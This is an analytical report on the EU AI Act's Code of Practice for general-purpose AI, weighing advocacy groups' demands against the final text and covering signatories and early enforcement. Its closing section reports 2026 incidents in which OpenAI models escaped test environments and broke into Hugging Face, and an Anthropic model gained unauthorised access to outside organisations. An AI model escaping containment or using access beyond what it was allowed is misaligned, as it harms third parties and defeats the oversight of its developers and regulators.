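Civil society groups had the opposite complaint. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that took part in the working groups, commented on all three drafts. On the first, it asked the drafters to recognise large-scale violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk. On the second, it counted 30 uses of phrases such as "are encouraged" and wanted firm requirements instead, along with published risk assessments and independent evaluation. It thought the third draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

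The Act supports these demands no better than it supports the industry's. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so the request to list them had a sound basis. But CAIDP also wanted risk assessments before release for all general-purpose AI models, while Article 55 covers only those with systemic risk. Adopting that proposal would have taken the Code beyond the Act, which was what CCIA complained about.

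CAIDP's objection to the transparency rules has a similar problem. The group complained that the third draft required providers to disclose only "contact details", which is roughly true of what the public would receive under the documentation measure. But the Act does not require providers to publish this documentation, and the public summary of training data had its own template. CAIDP could have objected more strongly to the decision to narrow the publication of safety frameworks and model reports, since the chairs said that publishing them was already common industry practice.

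The Center for Data Innovation had a stronger case against the choice of risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, also objected that the first draft neglected "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights" in favour of theoretical dangers of unclear likelihood (CDT 2024). This is close to the Center for Data Innovation's distinction between observed and speculative risk, but the Center hoped to limit what providers must do about harms that had not occurred, while CDT wanted better protection against existing ones. The third draft put loss of control ahead of discrimination, and reversing that order would have partly satisfied both organisations.

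The chairs gave two reasons for leaving some risks off the main list. They wanted to focus on dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires, and they thought other rules, including EU data protection law and the Act's own rules for AI systems, dealt better with the rest. The first reason is reasonable, since much weaker models can discriminate too. The second resembles the Center's advice to avoid duplicating existing law, but relying on the rules for AI systems leaves a gap, because they fall mainly on downstream providers, who may be unable to correct a bias that comes from a model's training.

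Some lawmakers who had helped shape the Act also feared a weak Code. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks after the third draft that they were worried about the EU diluting its rules under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration. CCIA had appealed to the legislators' intentions to argue that the drafts were too strict. The lawmakers' later worries make it harder to claim that the legislature as a whole wanted a lighter Code, though they do not settle what the Act means.

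Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, sided with neither the industry nor its opponents. *On the EU AI Code of Practice* (Ball and Brundage 2024), their joint comment on the first draft, began with the history of the Act. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, "AI" largely meant narrow systems, such as software that checks factory products for defects. Legislators added general-purpose models late and left much of the detail to a code, which helps explain how both sides could accuse the drafters of departing from the Act.

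## June 2025 to December 2026: the final text and its first years

The final Code of July 2025 has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every signatory, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. The text met one of the six requests in the Center for Data Innovation's September 2024 submission, partly met three and went against two.

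| The Center's request | The final Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different disclosure for different audiences | A documentation form sorts items by recipient, and publication is optional | Met |
| Account for existing law; no added copyright burdens or compulsory technology | Signatories obey robots.txt, avoid pirate sites, guard against infringing output and handle complaints | Partly met |
| Risk categories and tests from international work | International guidance feeds into the search for risks, but the Code has its own list of four | Partly met |
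| Observed risks ahead of speculative ones | Signatories assess all four listed risks, whether or not the harm has ever happened | Not met |
| Innovation and adoption as the "core focus" | Innovation is one aim among several, as in Article 1 of the Act | Not met |
| Gradual development, within technical feasibility | The text is less detailed than the drafts and leaves its own updating to the AI Office | Partly met |

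### Documentation and copyright

The final text is closest to the Center's position in its documentation rules. It keeps the third draft's Model Documentation Form, which sorts items by recipient. Downstream providers receive a general description of the model's architecture and size, its inputs and outputs, its licence and intended uses, the software and hardware it needs, and the type and origin of its training data. The authorities can also ask for the reasons behind design choices, measures against bias in the data, and figures for computing power and energy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code recommends publishing the documentation but does not require it. The Center wanted the same approach for model cards.

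Signatories must keep the documentation for at least ten years. Article 53 sets no such period, but Article 54 sets the same ten years for the EU representatives that foreign providers must appoint. The drafters made a small addition to the law by extending this existing rule to European providers.

On copyright, the Center wanted the Code to focus on the text and data mining opt-out without mandating any technology. The final text, however, commits signatories to obey robots.txt, along with other machine-readable reservations once they are widely accepted and technically practical. EU-level discussions are to help decide which ones qualify. A reservation attached to a photograph rather than a website could qualify. The Code therefore leaves some room for better methods, as the Center wanted, but developers cannot choose for themselves which signals to obey.

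Several copyright measures have little to do with detecting opt-outs. Signatories may not get around paywalls, and their crawlers must skip websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. Signatories must take technical steps to reduce the risk of infringing output and prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service. They must also give rights holders a contact point for complaints and handle those complaints fairly and promptly.

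Some of these measures have a firmer legal basis than others. Article 53 requires a copyright policy that covers opt-outs "in particular", so the policy must cover more than opt-outs. The paywall rule follows from the Copyright Directive's condition of lawful access. The complaints procedure is harder to derive from either law. It may be a sensible way to find out whether a copyright policy works, but a provider could have a policy without one.

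The Code also encourages signatories that run a search engine to make sure that respecting an opt-out from AI training does not harm a site's indexing. A newspaper may otherwise hesitate to opt out, for fear that the company behind the crawler will rank its articles lower in search results. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, says this goes beyond copyright law. That seems right, since the Directive lets rights holders reserve their works but does not guarantee them visibility in search. Still, an opt-out is of little use to a publisher that loses readers by using it. Because the Code only encourages this protection, a search company that ignored it would not be breaking a firm commitment.

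More broadly, the Center asked for a study of sector-specific laws that overlap with the Act. The Code does not include one. Under the Code, following the copyright chapter is no substitute for complying with copyright law, so a signatory still has to check both.

### Which risks a signatory must assess

The safety chapter requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess the same four risks that the third draft singled out, which include cyberattacks and loss of control. Discrimination and privacy are still among the matters signatories consider when looking for further risks.

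According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories draw on officially endorsed guidance from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when they list possible risks. The Code largely lets signatories choose how to test their models. The methods it names include adversarial testing, standard benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do. A company that already runs such tests for the American or British institute can probably reuse much of the work, which was the aim of the Center's request, but the Code does not guarantee that the AI Office will accept the results.

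The drafters went against the Center on speculative risk. The Center had warned against a Code that was merely an exercise in forecasting, but the final text makes forecasting compulsory. The safety chapter's opening principles invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Signatories must write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not reached, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far.

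The chapter also requires signatories to study patterns in past incidents, monitor their models after release and use what they learn in the next assessment. The Code uses the record of past harm as evidence, whereas the Center wanted to use it mainly to decide which risks should carry obligations.

The Code allows a model to carry some risk. The signatory sets its own criteria for how much is acceptable, justifies them, and adds a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, the signatory must fix the problem or hold the model back.

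### Purpose and updating

The Center did not get the single purpose it wanted, since the Code's stated objective repeats the several aims of Article 1 of the Act. It had more success with its request for gradual, feasible development. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a law firm's briefing, observes that the drafters cut detail on risk frameworks and relied more on general principles. This gives companies room to develop their own methods but less certainty about what will satisfy the AI Office. The Commission also said that in the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

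The updating provisions mostly concern the signatories' own documents. A company must review its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a marked change in what its models can do. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any update within five business days. The Code's first release, to use the Center's software terms, came out in July 2025, and interface counted creating mechanisms to update it among the tasks that the AI Office still had to carry out.

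### The Center's statements after June 2025

No statement by the Center on the July 2025 text has been found. The Center wrote often about European regulation from June 2025 on, but only one of these publications, from January 2026, was found to mention the Code.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Written Evidence Submission on the European Union’s Apply AI Strategy* (2025) is dated 3 June, five weeks before the Code appeared. The strategy was the Commission's plan to get more European businesses and public bodies to use AI. The Center wanted simpler regulation for companies of every size, including large developers of foundation models, because smaller businesses build on their products. It complained of legal uncertainty and of compliance obligations that differ between member states. The complaint about legal uncertainty could apply to the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which the Code was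 about to set out in more detail. The complaint about national differences fits those duties poorly, since the AI Office supervises them for the whole EU. The Center also asked for clear compliance guidance and simpler documentation, both of which a good Code would supply.

When the Commission released the finished strategy, Castro (2025), in *Brussels Can’t Fix AI Adoption Without Fixing Its Regulations*, blamed Europe's slow adoption on a "stifling regulatory climate—starting with the AI Act itself". He said many businesses were staying out of AI because they feared regulators. His claim is about companies that use AI, whereas the Code is for companies that develop models. The EU AI Act Newsletter carried the objection that the Act could hardly explain Europe's lag when many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. The objection is not decisive, because businesses can hesitate over rules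 they see coming, but Castro's short statement offered no evidence that they had.

A week later the Center made a much stronger version of its request for a single purpose. In *Wake up, Europe. It’s Time to Get Serious About Innovation*, Bhatti complained that the EU had adopted an "innovation principle" in 2016 and then ignored it. She suggested a European Innovation Protection Board that could overrule other EU bodies, including the AI Office, when they gave too little weight to innovation. In 2024 the Center had only asked the AI Office to state that innovation came first. The proposed board could have enforced that priority against the AI Office, and presumably could have blocked measures in the Code.

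On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. Writing for the Center in *Until Europe Admits Its Regulatory Mistakes*, Bhatti (2025) welcomed the proposed delays to parts of the Act. But she thought the Commission was treating bad rules as if they were only badly implemented, and she objected that "the heaviest burdens remain on large companies". The Center's September 2024 submission had accepted the Act and asked for a light way to comply with it. By the end of 2025 the Center objected to the Act itself, which a code of practice could not change.

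In December, Bhatti (2025), in *Europe Writes the Rules and the World Pays the Price*, criticised the "Brussels Effect", by which other countries adopt EU rules to keep access to the European market. She noted that some AI companies were delaying or avoiding launches in Europe, but did not name any. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), published in August, expected the EU's rules to stay controversial as many countries moved away from strict regulation, but considered them a source of valuable lessons for other governments.

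Bhatti (2026) comments on the Code itself in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a long report mostly about data protection and online platforms. She cited two refusals as signs of the Act's rigidity. Elon Musk's company xAI had declined to endorse most of the Code, calling it "detrimental to innovation", and Meta had declined to sign at all. Her account is accurate but incomplete, since xAI did sign the safety and security chapter, the longest and most demanding of the three. The company objected to the rest, particularly copyright. Bhatti also did not compare the refusals with the much longer list of companies that had signed.

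Bhatti also wrongly wrote that compliance with the Code brings a presumption of conformity, a common mistake that makes signing look more valuable than it is. Mishcon de Reya's *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that compliance brings no such presumption. The Code also lets signatories decide, within limits, how much risk to accept, so her broader complaint that European entrepreneurs must "prove zero risk" does not describe it.

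### Who signed, and what the burden has been

About two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025. RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon among those that had signed or said they would, and Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI also joined. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures beyond the scope of the Act. His brief statement did not identify those measures. ITIF's corporate supporters were therefore divided, with Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft signing or saying they would, and Meta refusing.

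Google signed the Code with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals or the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. CCIA, the trade association that had criticised the drafts, said when the Code was published that it still placed a disproportionate burden on providers. The Commission had promised less administrative work and more legal certainty for companies that signed.

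These events count against the strongest form of the Center's 2024 warning, that excessive requirements would drive companies out of the EU or keep them from entering. Most leading American developers signed the Code, and xAI signed the part with the heaviest duties. But a signature is poor evidence that the burden is light, because demonstrating compliance another way may cost more.

The evidence is better for a milder version of the warning, that European users get products late. In its June 2025 submission, the Center for Data Innovation cited two cases from that April. Google had held back an AI feature in most member states, and Meta had excluded the EU from its Llama 4 multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Both decisions came before the final Code and before Articles 53 and 55 applied, and the Center did not connect either case to those articles. In *EU Competitiveness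 Hinges on Digital Adoption, Not Digital Regulation* (2024), the Center had complained of earlier delays, from before the first draft. Bhatti's 2026 report mentions Apple's warning that its Apple Intelligence tools might reach Europe late, but she attributes that to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

The costs are even less clear. Bhatti's report gives figures for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, including an estimate that it reduced European firms' profits by an average of 8.1%. Her discussion of the AI Act contains no comparable number, and no published figure for the cost of following the Code has been found. A fair test would compare signatories with Meta, or European release dates before and after August 2025, while separating the Act's effects from those of privacy and competition law. Without such a test, the Center's prediction of a heavy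 burden is plausible but unproven.

### Enforcement begins

The Digital Omnibus changes to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the changes postponed rules on high-risk systems and on watermarking AI-generated content. The Commission's powers over model providers began on schedule on 2 August. It can now demand information, evaluate models, and require providers to reduce risks or to restrict or recall a model.

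The Code soon faced its first test, which involved two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that during cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI's models escaped from test environments meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, through a previously unknown flaw. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

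Both companies disclosed what had happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the AI Office's response in October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Code's safety chapter includes commitments on all three, so the AI Office can compare the companies' answers with what they signed.

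On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month, though Faisal adds that the decision might slip into January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It had not yet found that either company had broken the law.

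It may have difficulty doing so. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think a research exemption places the tests outside the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Article 55, however, covers risks from development, and it would achieve little there if everything before release were exempt. Whether the exemption applies could depend largely on whether the models were already on the market. Critics of the third draft had raised a similar problem when they objected to requests about models that a company uses only internally.

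Whatever the legal outcome, the incidents make the Center's distinction between observed and speculative risks harder to apply. In 2024, most people would have considered the risk that an AI agent could leave its test environment and attack another company speculative. By the end of summer 2026, this had happened at two developers. The possibility that a developer could permanently lose the ability to stop a model is still speculative. "Loss of control" now covers both risks, so a Code that assigned obligations by risk category would have to treat them alike or split the category with each new incident.

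A defender of the Center could answer that gradual development lets the AI Office add an obligation once a harm occurs. That is reasonable when the victims can recover from the first case. But the original Code took more than nine months to draft, and if it had left out loss of control, the AI Office would have had only the general wording of Article 55 on that risk when the 2026 incidents occurred. The Center's concern about feasibility looks stronger, because OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation of the kind that providers run to find dangers before release. A requirement to test for dangerous abilities therefore also has to ensure that the test itself is safe.
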